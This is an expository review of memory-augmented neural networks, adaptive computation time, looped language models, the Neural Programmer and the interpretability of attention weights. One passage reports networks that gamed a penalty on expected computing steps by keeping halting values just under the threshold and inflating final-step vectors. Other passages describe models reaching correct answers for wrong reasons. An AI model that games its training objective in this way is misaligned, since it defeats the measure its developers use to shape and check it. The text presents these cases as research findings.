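The copy task tests whether a network can store a long sequence and reproduce it. The network receives a sequence of random eight-bit vectors and an end marker, then must output the whole sequence without further input. Graves and colleagues compared three networks trained on sequences of 1 to 20 vectors: a neural Turing machine with a feedforward controller, one with an LSTM controller, and an LSTM alone. The feedforward version had only 17,162 parameters.

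Both neural Turing machines learned much faster than the LSTM and reached a lower error. The difference was larger on sequences longer than any in training. The neural Turing machine copied sequences of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. At length 120, it made a few small errors and one large one, repeating a vector and so shifting all the later vectors one step back. The LSTM was almost perfect up to length 20 but failed on longer sequences, and the part it copied correctly shrank as the sequence grew.

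In the repeat-copy task, the network also receives a number and has to output the sequence that many times, followed by an end marker. Training used sequences of 1 to 10 vectors and 1 to 10 repetitions. Both designs learned the task perfectly, though the neural Turing machine did so much faster. Graves and colleagues then doubled the sequence length and the number of repetitions in separate tests. The LSTM failed both. The neural Turing machine copied the longer sequences almost perfectly. It also kept repeating fairly accurately past ten repetitions, but it did not keep track of the count and put an end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. Graves and colleagues suspect this happened because they had supplied the count as a single number scaled to the training range.

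### What the traces showed

Graves and colleagues plotted the weights of the read and write heads at each step of a copy task. Each head put nearly all its weight on one slot at a time. During the input, the write head moved forward one slot per step. During the output, the read head went through the same slots in the same order, and the vectors it read matched those the write head had added. They summarised this as a short program that writes each input vector to the current slot and moves forward by one, then returns to the start and reads the slots in turn. The read head returns to the start by matching content, then moves forward by shifts. On repeat copy, it went through the sequence once for each repetition and seemed to use an extra slot to return to the start.

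This is unusually strong evidence about how a network works, because a copying algorithm is known. We can list in advance which slot the algorithm should write and read at each step, then check the trace against the list. No such list of correct weights exists for a translated sentence. Using random bits also strengthens the evidence, because a network can't predict them and must have stored them, whereas a translation decoder can often predict the next word from the words before it. With a feedforward controller, the memory is the only place to store the bits.

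The inferred program also predicts how the network handles sequences longer than those it was trained on. Such a loop should work at any length until the memory is full, and Graves and colleagues found that the limit was the 128 slots, after which the write head wrapped around and overwrote earlier vectors. The duplicated vector at length 120 is also the kind of error that a slip in a head's position would cause.

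Still, the published trace covers a single test sequence, and Graves and colleagues say only that they believe the program summarises the network's operations. They do not report changing one memory slot during a run to see whether only the matching output changed. With an LSTM controller, some information could also pass through the controller's state.

Their associative recall task shows that attention positions alone can be misleading. The network received 2 to 6 items of three vectors each, then one of these items again, and had to output the item that came after it. The read head seemed to jump directly to the right answer, even though the query didn't contain it. At the marker after each item, the network had written a compressed version of that item to a slot. When the query came, it computed the same compressed version, found it by content and moved on by one slot. Graves and colleagues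 had to examine the keys and the vectors added to memory, as well as the read and write weights, to work this out.

Traces of the network's memory use also explained an error on one task and an unexpected method on another. The error came in predicting the next bit of a sequence, where each bit's probability depended on the previous five bits. The best approach was to count what had followed each five-bit pattern, and the network returned to the same slot whenever a pattern recurred, as counting requires. At one clear mistake, it appears to have used the wrong slot, probably because it mixed up the patterns 01101 and 01111.

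The other task was to sort vectors by their priority numbers. Graves and colleagues suspected that the network used each vector's priority to choose where to write it, and a linear function of the priority, fitted to the observed positions, matched them closely. The network then only had to read the slots in order. *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* calls this "kind of" cheating and notes that the neural Turing machine still could not add or multiply numbers.

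### The differentiable neural computer

The neural Turing machine has no way to prevent stored blocks from overlapping or to mark a slot as free for reuse. Once the write head jumps to a distant slot, the read head also can't recover the order of the writes before and after the jump. Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, addressed these faults with a successor, the differentiable neural computer (DNC). It keeps the weighted read, the erase-and-add write and matching by content, but replaces shifts between neighbouring slots with a record of which slots are in use and the order in which the network wrote to them.

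The usage u(i) of a slot is a number between 0 and 1. Each write raises it, and a free gate f_h on each read head h can lower it after a read:

u(i) ← (u(i) + w(i) − u(i) · w(i)) · Π_h (1 − f_h · w_h(i))

Here w(i) is the slot's previous write weight and w_h(i) its previous weight for read head h. To find room for new content, the DNC sorts the slots by usage. Each slot's allocation weight is (1 minus its usage) times the product of the usages of all less-used slots. For slots with usages 0.2, 0.9 and 1, the allocation weights are 0.8, 0.02 and 0, so most of the write goes to the emptiest slot. Sorting is discrete, so the allocation weights jump when two slots change places in the order. The designers ignored these jumps when they computed the gradient, because the jumps did not seem to matter for learning.

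A table L records the order of writing. L(i, j) is close to 1 if the network wrote to slot i straight after slot j. After each write, the DNC updates it:

L(i, j) ← (1 − w(i) − w(j)) · L(i, j) + w(i) · p(j)

where p(j) is the degree to which slot j was the last one written before this, and L(i, i) stays at 0. Multiplying a read head's previous weights by L moves them forward to the slots written next, and multiplying by the transpose of L moves them backward. The controller sets how much each read head relies on the forward weights, the backward weights and matching by content.

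The first test used bAbI, a set of 20 types of artificial question about short stories. In one story, John is in the playground and picks up the football, and the question is where the football is. A single DNC trained on all 20 types had an average error of 3.8 per cent and failed 2 types, meaning its error on them was above 5 per cent. The best earlier system trained on all types together had an average error of 7.5 per cent and failed 6. The DNC figures come from the best of 20 training runs, chosen on separate validation data.

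In the graph tasks, the network received a list of connections in random order and then a question about them. *Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016) gives the example of working out where a passenger ends up after travelling one stop from Bond Street on the Central line, four on the Circle line and two on the Jubilee line. The DNC trained only on random graphs. On the London Underground map, it answered 98.8 per cent of these seven-step questions correctly, but when the shortest route between two stations had four steps, it found that route only 55.3 per cent of the time. On a family tree, it identified 81.8 per cent of four-step relationships correctly. After almost two million examples, the best LSTM from an extensive search averaged 37 per cent on the first and simplest route-following lesson.

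The DNC's traces on the Underground task fit a recognisable method. The DNC wrote each connection to its own slot. When it answered, one read head retrieved the instructions in the order they were written, while another found the next connection by matching content. A classifier trained to decode the second head's key recovered a starting station and a line but no destination, and the slot retrieved with that key held the complete connection.

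The designers also trained networks to copy sequences with the table L switched off, and these networks could not easily solve the task. This result is better evidence of what the table does than a picture would be, because it shows the effect of removing the table.

The evidence that the DNC plans is weaker. In a puzzle about moving blocks, a classifier could read the network's first move from the memory as soon as the network had stored the goal, many steps before it moved. The classifier was 89 per cent accurate, compared with 17 per cent for guessing from the frequency of moves. The designers concluded that the DNC had made a plan. A classifier can show that the information is in the memory, but not that the network used it to choose the move.

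*Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness* later identified faults in the DNC's addressing. The paper describes the most serious as matching by content against the entire slot, including the value to be retrieved, which the key can't contain because the network doesn't have it yet. This makes the weights noisy and flat. The weights also blur exponentially when the network follows the order of writing over many reads. Both faults make answers less accurate and traces harder to read.

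### Memory networks and stacks

Other researchers built simpler memories around the same time. Memory networks appeared in 2014 and, according to *Lie Access Neural Turing Machine* (2016), focused less on learning sequences and more on answering questions. The end-to-end version of 2015, which gradient descent can train throughout, had the 7.5 per cent error on bAbI. It stores each sentence of a story as a pair of vectors, a key and a value. The question becomes the query for soft attention over these pairs, and the network adds the resulting average to the query. It can then repeat this lookup, called a "hop", with the new query. For the question about the football, one hop could find that John picked it up and the next that John is in the playground. The network only reads the sentence vectors, so it does not need erasing or allocation.

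Stack-augmented networks instead restrict access to the memory. A stack is a list in which a program can add (push) or remove (pop) only the top item. The version by Joulin and Mikolov (2015) does both at once, in proportion to two weights. If the stack holds 5 on top of 3, and the network pushes 1 with weight 0.9 and pops with weight 0.1, the new top is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 3 = 1.2. A stack suits tasks with nested structure, such as matching brackets, and the network has far less to learn about where to read and write. Other researchers built similar soft versions of queues and lists open at both ends.

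### Difficulty of training

Graves and colleagues published no code for the neural Turing machine, and other programmers had trouble reproducing it. Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, found seven open-source versions. Users or developers of three of them reported that training failed because gradients sometimes became "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation. Others learned slowly or came with no information on learning speed.

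The original paper leaves several choices open, and Collier and Beel suspected that the initial content of the memory mattered most. They compared three options: the same tiny constant (10^−6) in every position, random values, and values learned in training. They trained each network ten times on each task. The table shows how many times faster the networks with constant values reached near-zero error, based on the median run.

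| Task | Compared with learned values | Compared with random values |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 3.5 | random values did not solve the task in the time allowed |
| Repeat copy | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| Associative recall | 1.15 | 5.3 |

Five of the seven open-source versions used random values. Perhaps these cause trouble because matching by content then arbitrarily favours some slots, whereas identical slots all start with the same weight. Collier and Beel did not test this explanation.

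With constant values, Collier and Beel's training was stable. On the copy task, their neural Turing machine learned 1.2 times more slowly than a DNC and four to five times faster than an LSTM. The LSTM did not learn associative recall in the time allowed. They tested on the same range of lengths as in training, so their results support the original claims about learning speed but not those about longer sequences. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Aleš (2016) reports highly accurate copies of sequences six times as long as those in training. Aleš attributes the difficulty of training to depth, because each step of the sequence adds several operations to the chain of derivatives.

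### The cost of touching every slot

As with other soft attention, the computation for each read and write grows in proportion to the number of slots, N. The DNC's table of write order grows faster, since it has N² entries. The largest memories in the DNC experiments had 512 slots, so the table had about 262,000 entries. The DNC's designers thought real data might require a million slots, which would give the table a trillion entries.

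They also tried an approximation that keeps only the K largest weights, sets the rest to zero and drops very small entries from the table. With K = 8, the table for a million slots has at most eight million entries. On a copy task with K = 5, they found no systematic difference in error between the approximation and the full table.

Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, applied the idea to the reads and writes themselves. Their Sparse Access Memory ran 1,000 times faster than comparable dense models and used 3,000 times less physical memory. It needed about as many training examples as existing models and could handle tasks with hundreds of thousands of steps and stored items. Gradient descent can still train it end to end because the few slots it uses have graded weights.

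*Dynamic Neural Turing Machine* (2016) gives each memory slot a learned address vector alongside its content, and tests both soft weights and a discrete choice of a single slot on bAbI. The discrete choice has the noisy gradients of hard attention, but its trace is easier to interpret because slots the head did not choose contributed nothing to that read.

### Explicit memory in models of 2025 and 2026

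Current language models make little use of this kind of memory. A transformer stores a key and a value for each earlier word or piece of a word and retrieves them by content with softmax weights, so matching by content has become standard. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still classes this store as implicit memory, because its rules of access are fixed and the model has no separate means of addressing or updating it. The paper reserves the term "explicit memory" for a distinct component with its own storage and retrieval operations, which is closer to the 2014 design.

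Their survey lists several recent models with explicit memory. LM2 (2025) has dedicated memory slots. Titans (2025) stores information in the parameters of a memory module, which it updates by gradient descent while the model is in use. It regulates these updates using a measure of how surprising the input is. Engram (2025) finds its slots by hashing, a fixed calculation that turns an input into an address, so it doesn't have to compare a key with every slot. After training, the model reads these slots but doesn't write to them.

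Some recurrent layers also still erase before adding. They keep a matrix as their state and remove an old value before writing a new one. Models that run out of space must decide which stored words to drop, much as the DNC had to decide which memory to free. Zhoubian and colleagues list irreversible loss as a main risk of methods that drop words. The mechanisms they survey do not include moving a head from slot to slot by a learned shift, which was essential to the copying program.

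A system can also keep its controller and memory separate without attention weights over slots. In *LLM-as-RNN*, Lu, Tamo and colleagues (2026) describe a language model with fixed parameters that keeps a memory of limited length in ordinary text, and they name the neural Turing machine and the DNC as forerunners. After each prediction, the model receives feedback and rewrites the memory, so it can remove an earlier mistake. On hospital records, one model predicted the main diagnosis at the next visit correctly in 64.3 per cent of cases, compared with 44.8 per cent when it received the full history. Part of the gain may come from the feedback, which the full-history version did not get. Lu and colleagues present the readable memory as a way to audit the system. People can read what the model stored at each step, but to find out whether a particular sentence affected a prediction, they would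 have to change or delete it and run the model again.

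## Attention over computing steps and operations

An ordinary recurrent network updates its hidden state once for each input, whether the input is easy or hard. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) describes a way for the network to learn how many updates to make. The number of steps is a discrete choice, and adaptive computation time (ACT) replaces it with a weighted average over the steps. The Neural Programmer, published a few months earlier, does the same for the choice of operation to run on a table. Both produce something people can read, a count of steps for ACT and a short program for the Neural Programmer.

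### Halting values and the ponder cost

For each input, an ACT network repeats its usual update several times, which gives a series of intermediate states s_1, s_2, … and outputs y_1, y_2, … A flag in the input marks the first pass. After each update, a small unit computes a halting value between 0 and 1 from the current state:

h_n = σ(W · s_n + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into that range. The halting values draw on a budget of 1. The network stops at the first step N where their sum reaches 1 − ε, with ε = 0.01 in Graves's experiments. Each earlier step gets its halting value as its weight, and the last step gets the remainder:

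R = 1 − (h_1 + … + h_(N−1))

The network then passes on the weighted averages of the states and of the outputs.

Suppose the halting values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. Their running total is 0.3, then 0.8, then 1.2, so the network stops at step three. The weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Any third halting value of 0.19 or more would have stopped the computation at that step and given the same weights.

With no charge for computing, the network would tend to take as many steps as it could. Graves therefore added a ponder cost to the loss:

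total loss = L + τ · (sum of N + R over all inputs)

In the example the ponder cost is 3 + 0.2 = 3.2. The time penalty τ sets how much weight computation gets relative to accuracy. N is a whole number and gives no useful gradient, but R changes smoothly with the earlier halting values. If the second value rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cost falls to 3.1. When it reaches 0.69, the network stops after two steps with weights 0.3 and 0.7, and the cost jumps from about 3.01 to 2.7. Graves wrongly described the cost as smooth in an earlier version of his paper, and Olah was among those who pointed out the jumps. Training ignores these jumps. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) plots the same kind of jump and proposes a probabilistic alternative.

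For every step before the last, the gradient is

∂(total loss)/∂h_n = ∂L/∂y · (y_n − y_N) + ∂L/∂s · (s_n − s_N) − τ

Raising an early halting value moves weight from the last step to the earlier one. The first two terms measure how this changes the error, and τ always pushes weight towards the earlier step.

Graves also tried penalizing the expected number of steps, but the networks learned to keep the penalty low while still taking extra steps. They set the first halting value just below the threshold, so almost all the weight went to step one and further steps added very little to the penalty. They then made the vectors from the final step so large that they dominated the average despite their tiny weight. So the size of a weight alone doesn't show how much an item contributes to a weighted average.

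### Results on synthetic tasks and text

Graves tested ACT on four artificial tasks and one real one, training 20 networks for each value of the time penalty. In the parity task, the network received a single vector of 64 numbers and had to decide whether it contained an odd number of ones. Networks without ACT were wrong almost 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Networks with ACT and a time penalty of 0.03 or less had a mean error below 5 per cent. This task strongly favours ACT, because a network that makes only one update per input can't use its recurrent connection on a single vector.

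The logic task required a chain of up to ten logical operations for each input. ACT reduced the share of sequences with a mistake from about 20 per cent to almost zero when the penalty was 0.01 or less. The addition task required a running total of numbers with up to five digits, and networks with ACT solved the task at every penalty tested. ACT reduced the error on sorting up to 15 numbers from about 12 to about 6 per cent, but the best networks needed roughly nine times as much computation.

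In some cases, ponder time seemed to vary sensibly with difficulty. For addition, the number of steps grew roughly in line with the number of digits, and the most efficient networks took about one extra step per digit, as in long addition. Some of the logic networks, however, took more than ten steps to evaluate a single operation, the easiest input of all.

In the task with real data, the network predicted the next character in Wikipedia text. ACT made little difference to the error, but Graves found a pattern in the ponder time for each character. The network took more steps at spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops. It did not take more at two long identification numbers, even though its predictions there were uncertain and often wrong. Graves suggested that the network used the extra steps to predict the next word or clause, and that ponder time could help find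 boundaries in data.

These plots correctly record how many steps the network ran, but both text plots come from one network. Error rates were similar with and without ACT, so there is little reason to think that the extra steps at a full stop improved the predictions. Graves did not test whether they did, for example by moving the extra steps to other characters.

### A fixed number of steps

ACT allows more than one update per input and lets the number of updates vary. Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, separated the effects of these two changes by testing a network that repeats every input a fixed number of times and passes on the last state. They counted a task as solved at 98 per cent accuracy. The table gives the adaptive network's results for the penalty at which it solved each task fastest.

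| Task | Number of repeats | Average repeats | Training steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | adaptive | 1.81 | 53,000 |
| Parity | fixed | 2 | 22,000 |
| Addition | adaptive | 5.08 | 899,000 |
| Addition | fixed | 3 | 997,000 |
| Addition | fixed | 5 | 514,000 |

A fixed number of repeats did about as well or better, so most of the benefit on these tasks seems to come from the extra updates. This result also affects how to read Graves's addition plot, because if three updates are enough to add numbers with up to five digits, a network doesn't need one step per digit, even if some networks learn to work that way.

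Fojo and colleagues compared the two methods only on parity and addition, not on text. Their adaptive network failed on addition at two of four penalties, whereas Graves reported success at all of them. They used a higher learning rate and no parallel training, which may have put ACT at a disadvantage. Both methods need a setting chosen by hand, but Fojo and colleagues argue that a number of repeats is easier to understand than a time penalty. Graves named sensitivity to the penalty as a weakness of ACT.

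### Learned halting in looped language models

Other researchers soon applied ACT elsewhere. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) used it to decide how many layers of an image network to run. *Learning to Reason With Adaptive Computation* (2016) describes ACT as a differentiable version of a "while" loop, whose body can include attention.

*PonderNet* (2021) treats each halting value as the probability of stopping at that step if the network has not already stopped. Halting values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 give stopping probabilities of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.14, with 0.21 left for later steps. ACT averages the outputs and computes one loss, whereas PonderNet computes a loss for each step's output and averages the losses, so the network learns to produce a usable answer at every step.

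Both designs reappeared in looped language models, which run each token (a word or piece of a word) through the same block of transformer layers several times. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, a family of such models with up to four loops and a learned exit gate. If the gate gives more weight to late loops, those loops get more of the training signal and improve further, so the gate gives them even more weight. Ouro's training therefore includes a term that rewards spreading the exit probabilities over all the loops.

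Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained looped models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and a maximum of eight loops. Some of the models learned from a weighted mixture of the states from all loops, much as in ACT. The halting units in these models predicted an average of fewer than four loops per token. But the usual rule stops a token only when its accumulated halting probability reaches a threshold, here 90 per cent. Under that rule, the tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9 loops. A token can have a predicted average of 3.7 loops and still run all eight if 18 per cent of its probability is on the last loop, because only 82 per cent has accumulated by the seventh.

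The training loss caused this because it never evaluated the state of any single loop. When Wu and colleagues gave the output layers only the last state instead of the mixture, the loss rose by about 0.2 bits per byte of text, which is most of the difference between their smallest and largest models. Training with PonderNet's method, set to strongly favor early stopping, reduced the average to about three loops. But when the model generated 32 sequences together, each pass continued until the last token halted, which took 4.4 to 4.7 loops. A model without a halting unit was almost as good at that number of loops.

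Wu and colleagues also tested whether it matters which tokens get more loops, a test that Graves's text plots lacked. They kept the numbers of loops that the stopping rule had chosen but assigned them to tokens at random. The model lost about two fifths of its advantage over the model without a halting unit. So choosing which tokens get more loops helped, but less than having a model that works well with few loops. When they retrained the comparison model to work better with few loops, the advantage shrank to about a third of its original size, and most of what remained came from the choice of tokens.

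Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, found that the gate in the released Ouro models lets most tokens exit after two or three loops, depending on the threshold, and usually at the same depth as the previous token. They attribute this to the term that spreads the exit probabilities, because it applies to each token separately. They propose applying it to the average over a batch, so that easy and hard tokens can exit at different depths.

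Ouro's code also runs all four loops whatever the gate's output, because later tokens need keys and values from every loop. The exit depth therefore shows which loop the prediction came from, but not how much the model computed. Mishra and colleagues let later tokens reuse the keys and values from a token's last loop, which cut computation by up to 30 per cent without retraining and with little or no loss of performance. Even limited variation in depth can be useful. With this change, the 1.4-billion-parameter model averaged 58.0 per cent on four sets of questions with 2.63 loops per token, compared with 35.8 per cent at a fixed two loops and 60.5 per cent at three.

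A learned gate may not be the best way to choose how many loops a model runs. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) trained models on modular arithmetic with fixed weights for the losses at each loop, then added a rule that stops when the model's prediction is confident enough. This rule often matched or beat a learned gate. On Ouro, the built-in gate was competitive but not always the best. They attribute the problem mainly to training the gate and the model together, because the gate's weights also determine how much each loop learns. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) also reports a negative result for a learned depth selector, even though the loops themselves worked.

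### The Neural Programmer

Recurrent networks of the time were poor at exact arithmetic. In *Neural Programmer*, Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever (2015) gave a network built-in operations and trained it to answer questions about tables. The main operations were sum, count, difference, greater than, less than, "and", "or", printing entries and resetting the selection of rows.

One recurrent network reads the question and produces a vector q. A controller then works for four steps. At each step, it combines q with the state h of a second recurrent network, which records the earlier choices, and computes a weight for every operation:

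α_op = softmax(U · tanh(W [q; h]))

The matrix U holds one learned vector for each operation, so these vectors act as keys and the tanh term as the query. A similar formula gives a weight to every column, using vectors for the column names. The model runs all the operations on all the relevant columns and averages the results. For a numerical answer:

answer = α(count) · count + α(difference) · difference + Σ_j α(sum) · α(column j) · sum_j

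Suppose column A contains 10, 20 and 30, column B contains 1, 2 and 3, and the question asks for the sum of A. If the weights are 0.9 for sum, 0.1 for count, 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, the answer is

0.1 · 3 + 0.9 · (0.8 · 60 + 0.2 · 6) = 44.58

Since the correct answer is 60, gradient descent can increase the weights on sum and on column A. The training data contain only questions, tables and answers, so the model has to find suitable programs without any examples of them.

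To get the number for a comparison, such as the 50 in "greater than 50", the model takes a weighted average of all the numbers in the question. It also keeps a weight for each row, so that a later sum or count covers the rows selected by an earlier comparison. Training was difficult, but adding random noise to the gradients helped a lot.

After training, the model switches from soft to hard choice and runs only the operation and column with the largest weights, which produces a readable program. One test question asked for the sum of column H in rows where C was greater than 50.32 and E was less than 20.21. The model applied "greater" to C, "lesser" to E, then "and", then "sum" to H.

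Neural Programmer answered every artificial question correctly for tables with one column and about 99 per cent correctly for tables with up to ten. In the ten-column test, more than a third of the question patterns had not appeared in training. Accuracy fell to 89 per cent on five-column tables when questions could use different words for the same operation. An LSTM with attention reached only about 80 per cent on an easier one-column test, and 30 per cent when the numbers covered a wider range than in training. Built-in addition avoids this problem because it works for numbers of any size.

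Real questions were much harder. *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer* (2016) tested a revised version on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables with about 10,000 training examples. The test tables were new to the model, so it had to handle unfamiliar column names. A single model answered 34.2 per cent of the questions correctly, and a combination of 15 models answered 37.7 per cent.

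### Learning from recorded programs

*Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (2015) took a different approach that needs correct programs as training data, as *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* points out. Its network learned 21 programs, including addition, sorting and planning a path from images, and could build new programs from existing ones.

A recorded program shows the correct choice at each step, so training can directly make that choice more probable. The network doesn't have to run every operation and average the results. But someone must supply the programs. Answers are easier to collect, but many programs can produce the same answer, and training on answers alone rewards all of them equally.

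### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) examines a Neural Programmer that answered 33.5 per cent of WikiTableQuestions correctly. The paper uses a gradient-based measure to estimate how much each word of a question affected the choice of each operation and column, then tests the estimates by changing the questions.

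To find which nation had earned the most gold medals, the model's program excluded the last row of the table, picked the first remaining row and printed the nation. The word "gold" had triggered the operation "first", and the answer was correct because the table happened to list nations in order of gold medals. When Mudrakarta and colleagues tested the model on altered versions of the tables, including ones with reordered rows, its accuracy dropped from 33.5 to 23 per cent.

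Other choices of operation depended on words with little meaning. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered the operation "next", and removing it led to a wrong answer. Deleting such words from all the questions reduced accuracy to 28.5 per cent. Adding irrelevant phrases that contained trigger words reduced it further. Accuracy was 10.0 per cent with "in not a lot of words" at the end of each question, and 30.7 per cent with "please answer", which contains no trigger words. Four phrases with trigger words together reduced accuracy to 3.3 per cent, while two phrases without them together reduced it to 27.1 per cent. The importance measure had guided the choice of phrases, so this difference is good evidence that it had identified words the model relied on.

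The table also influenced the program regardless of the question. Mudrakarta and colleagues gave the model empty questions and found that, on average, 36.9 per cent of the operations it chose for real questions matched those it chose for an empty one. For medal tables, it tended to exclude the last row, probably because such tables often end with a row of totals. If a table has no such row, this can exclude the correct answer.

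The program accurately describes what the model did to the table. A careful reader of the medal program could see that the model never looked for a maximum. But the program does not show that "gold" triggered "first", that "at" triggered "next", or that the column names alone suggested some of the operations. Those causes lie in the controller, and Mudrakarta and colleagues found them only by measuring and changing its inputs.

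They found the same problem in a model that answers questions about images using an LSTM and attention. The model kept more than half of its original accuracy when they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions.

### From built-in operations to tool calls

Current language models usually make a discrete choice when they use a tool such as a calculator or a database. The model writes the tool's name and arguments as text, and another program runs that one call and returns the result. No gradient passes through the call, so developers train models on recorded examples of tool use, or with reinforcement learning that rewards successful outcomes. The recorded examples play much the same role as the recorded programs used to train the Neural Programmer-Interpreter. Training on outcomes has the same weakness as the Neural Programmer, because a sequence of calls can reach the right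 result for the wrong reason.

*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) applies looped models such as Ouro, which can vary their number of computing steps, to tasks that combine tool calls. It uses them both with a fixed number of loops and with the learned exit gate. The exit probabilities are soft weights during training, while each tool call is a hard choice.

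## Pictures of attention weights and the claim that they explain

People can read the Neural Programmer's choices as a program, but attention weights are hard to read as a table of numbers, so researchers draw them. Four kinds of picture became common, and researchers' claims about them varied widely in strength.

### The alignment grid

In the grids that Bahdanau and colleagues printed for their translation model, each column is a word of the English sentence and each row a word of the French translation. The shade of each square shows one weight, from black for 0 to white for 1. Each row sums to 1, so reading across it shows how the model weighted the English words in its average for that French word. The columns have no fixed sum, so an English word can be bright in several rows or in none.

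"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" prints four grids of attention weights, three of them for sentences drawn at random from the test sentences with 10 to 20 words and no unknown words. Most of the bright squares, which mark large weights, lie near the diagonal because English and French mostly share a word order. The phrase "European Economic Area" is an exception. The largest weight for "zone", the first word of the French phrase, is on "Area", and for the next two French words it moves back one English word at a time.

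Bahdanau and colleagues call the grid of attention weights "an intuitive way to inspect the (soft-)alignment" between the two sentences. They also write that it shows which source positions "were considered more important when generating the target word". A bilingual reader can check the alignment by looking at the words, but no one can tell from the grid how important each position was in the model's computation.

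In one example from Bahdanau and colleagues, the model translated "the man" as "l' homme". In French, "the" becomes le, la, les or l' depending on the next word, and the row of attention weights for "l'" has weight on both "the" and "man". Bahdanau and colleagues conclude that soft attention solved the problem by "letting the model look at both [the] and [man]". But their encoder reads the sentence in both directions, so the vector for "the" already carries information about "man", and the decoder may have needed only that vector. Testing this would require setting the weight on "man" to zero and checking whether the model still writes "l'".

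### The bright patch on a photograph

Xu and colleagues made one picture for each word of a caption. They took the word's 14 by 14 grid of attention weights, enlarged it sixteenfold in each direction to match the 224 by 224 pixel photograph, blurred it and laid it over the photograph. Bright areas have large weights.

*Show, Attend and Tell* says that pictures of attention weights "add an extra layer of interpretability to the output of the model" and that the alignments match human intuition very strongly. It also uses the pictures to diagnose mistaken captions, such as "A woman holding a clock in her hand" and "A man wearing a hat and a hat on a skateboard", but claims only that they give "an intuition as to why those mistakes were made". If the area highlighted for "clock" covers a round object, a reader may guess that the model mistook the object for a clock. But the same area could be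 highlighted if the decoder wrote "clock" mainly because the word often follows "holding a", so the picture suggests a cause without testing it.

The soft version of the model also has a part that the picture leaves out. It multiplies the whole weighted average by a number β between 0 and 1, which it computes from the decoder's previous state:

context vector = β · Σ_i α_i · a_i

The weights α_i sum to 1 whatever the value of β. If β is 0.9 for the word "frisbee" and 0.05 for the word "a", the patches for the two words can be equally bright, even though the context vector for "frisbee" is multiplied by a number eighteen times larger. So a bright patch shows which part of the image had the largest share of the weight, but not whether the image mattered much for that word.

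### The memory trace

A memory trace plots time along one axis and memory slots along the other, and the brightness of each square shows a head's weight on that slot at that step. A network that copies a sequence produces one diagonal line as it writes and another as it reads.

Olah and Carter make modest claims about these traces in *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks*. They write that "we can watch where they read and write, to better understand what they're doing", and about attention over images they write only "We can explicitly visualize this". They don't call the picture an explanation in either sentence.

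The trace is nevertheless the easiest of the four pictures to defend. A reader can check it against the known copying algorithm, and its labels are accurate because each weight is shown at the slot it applies to. The translation grid shows each weight next to a word, although the weight applies to a hidden state.

### Shaded words in a classified text

A model that classifies a text produces one output, so its attention weights form a grid with only one row. The usual picture is the text itself, with each word shaded according to its weight.

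Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, give the example of a film review that includes the phrase "what a waste of time". A bidirectional LSTM scored the review at 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative, and put a large attention weight on "waste". They write that it is "tempting to conclude" that this word was largely responsible for the score.

It is tempting to treat a heavily shaded word as the explanation for a model's output when a human reader would choose the same word. In translation, researchers can compare the weights with word alignments made by people, as Luong and colleagues did. A film review has no alignment with the label "negative", so readers can only compare the shading with their own opinion about which words matter.

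### From watching to explaining

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) made the most quoted statement of the strong claim in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, where they wrote that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Their claim goes well beyond Olah and Carter's, and beyond the "intuition" that Xu and colleagues hoped to get from mistaken captions.

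However, Li and colleagues qualified the claim in the same sentence, saying it holds at least for tasks that model an alignment between inputs and outputs, such as translation and summarization. They made the claim while surveying related work, in a paper that proposes a different method, which removes a word or part of a vector and measures how the model's prediction changes. They recommend this method partly because it also works for tasks that attention doesn't suit.

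Jain and Wallace quote the sentence without its restriction, to summarize a common view in language processing. They name six papers that claim attention makes models interpretable, including the captioning paper, and admit in a footnote that one of the two had made the claim himself. In another footnote they say that work on translation doesn't usually seem to emphasize interpretability. If they are right, researchers made the claim less often for translation, where Li and colleagues had thought it applied, than for tasks such as classification, where there is no alignment to model.

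### Predictions that need reasons

The claim matters most where someone has to act on a prediction, as in medicine. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), whose paper *RETAIN* is one of the six on Jain and Wallace's list, designed their model of patients' medical records to avoid the problem with labelling hidden states as inputs. They write that in a standard attention model, recurrence in the averaged vectors "hinders interpretation", so RETAIN averages vectors that each depend on a single visit to the doctor and uses recurrent networks only to compute the weights.

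Each visit j is a list x_j of medical codes for diagnoses, medicines and procedures, with a 1 for each code present. The model works in four steps:

1. It turns each visit into a vector by a matrix multiplication, v_j = E · x_j.
2. One recurrent network reads the visits from the latest to the earliest and gives each visit a weight α_j, using softmax.
3. A second recurrent network gives each visit a vector β_j with components between −1 and 1, which scales the components of v_j separately.
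4. The model computes c = Σ_j α_j · (β_j ⊙ v_j) and predicts the risk from W · c + b.

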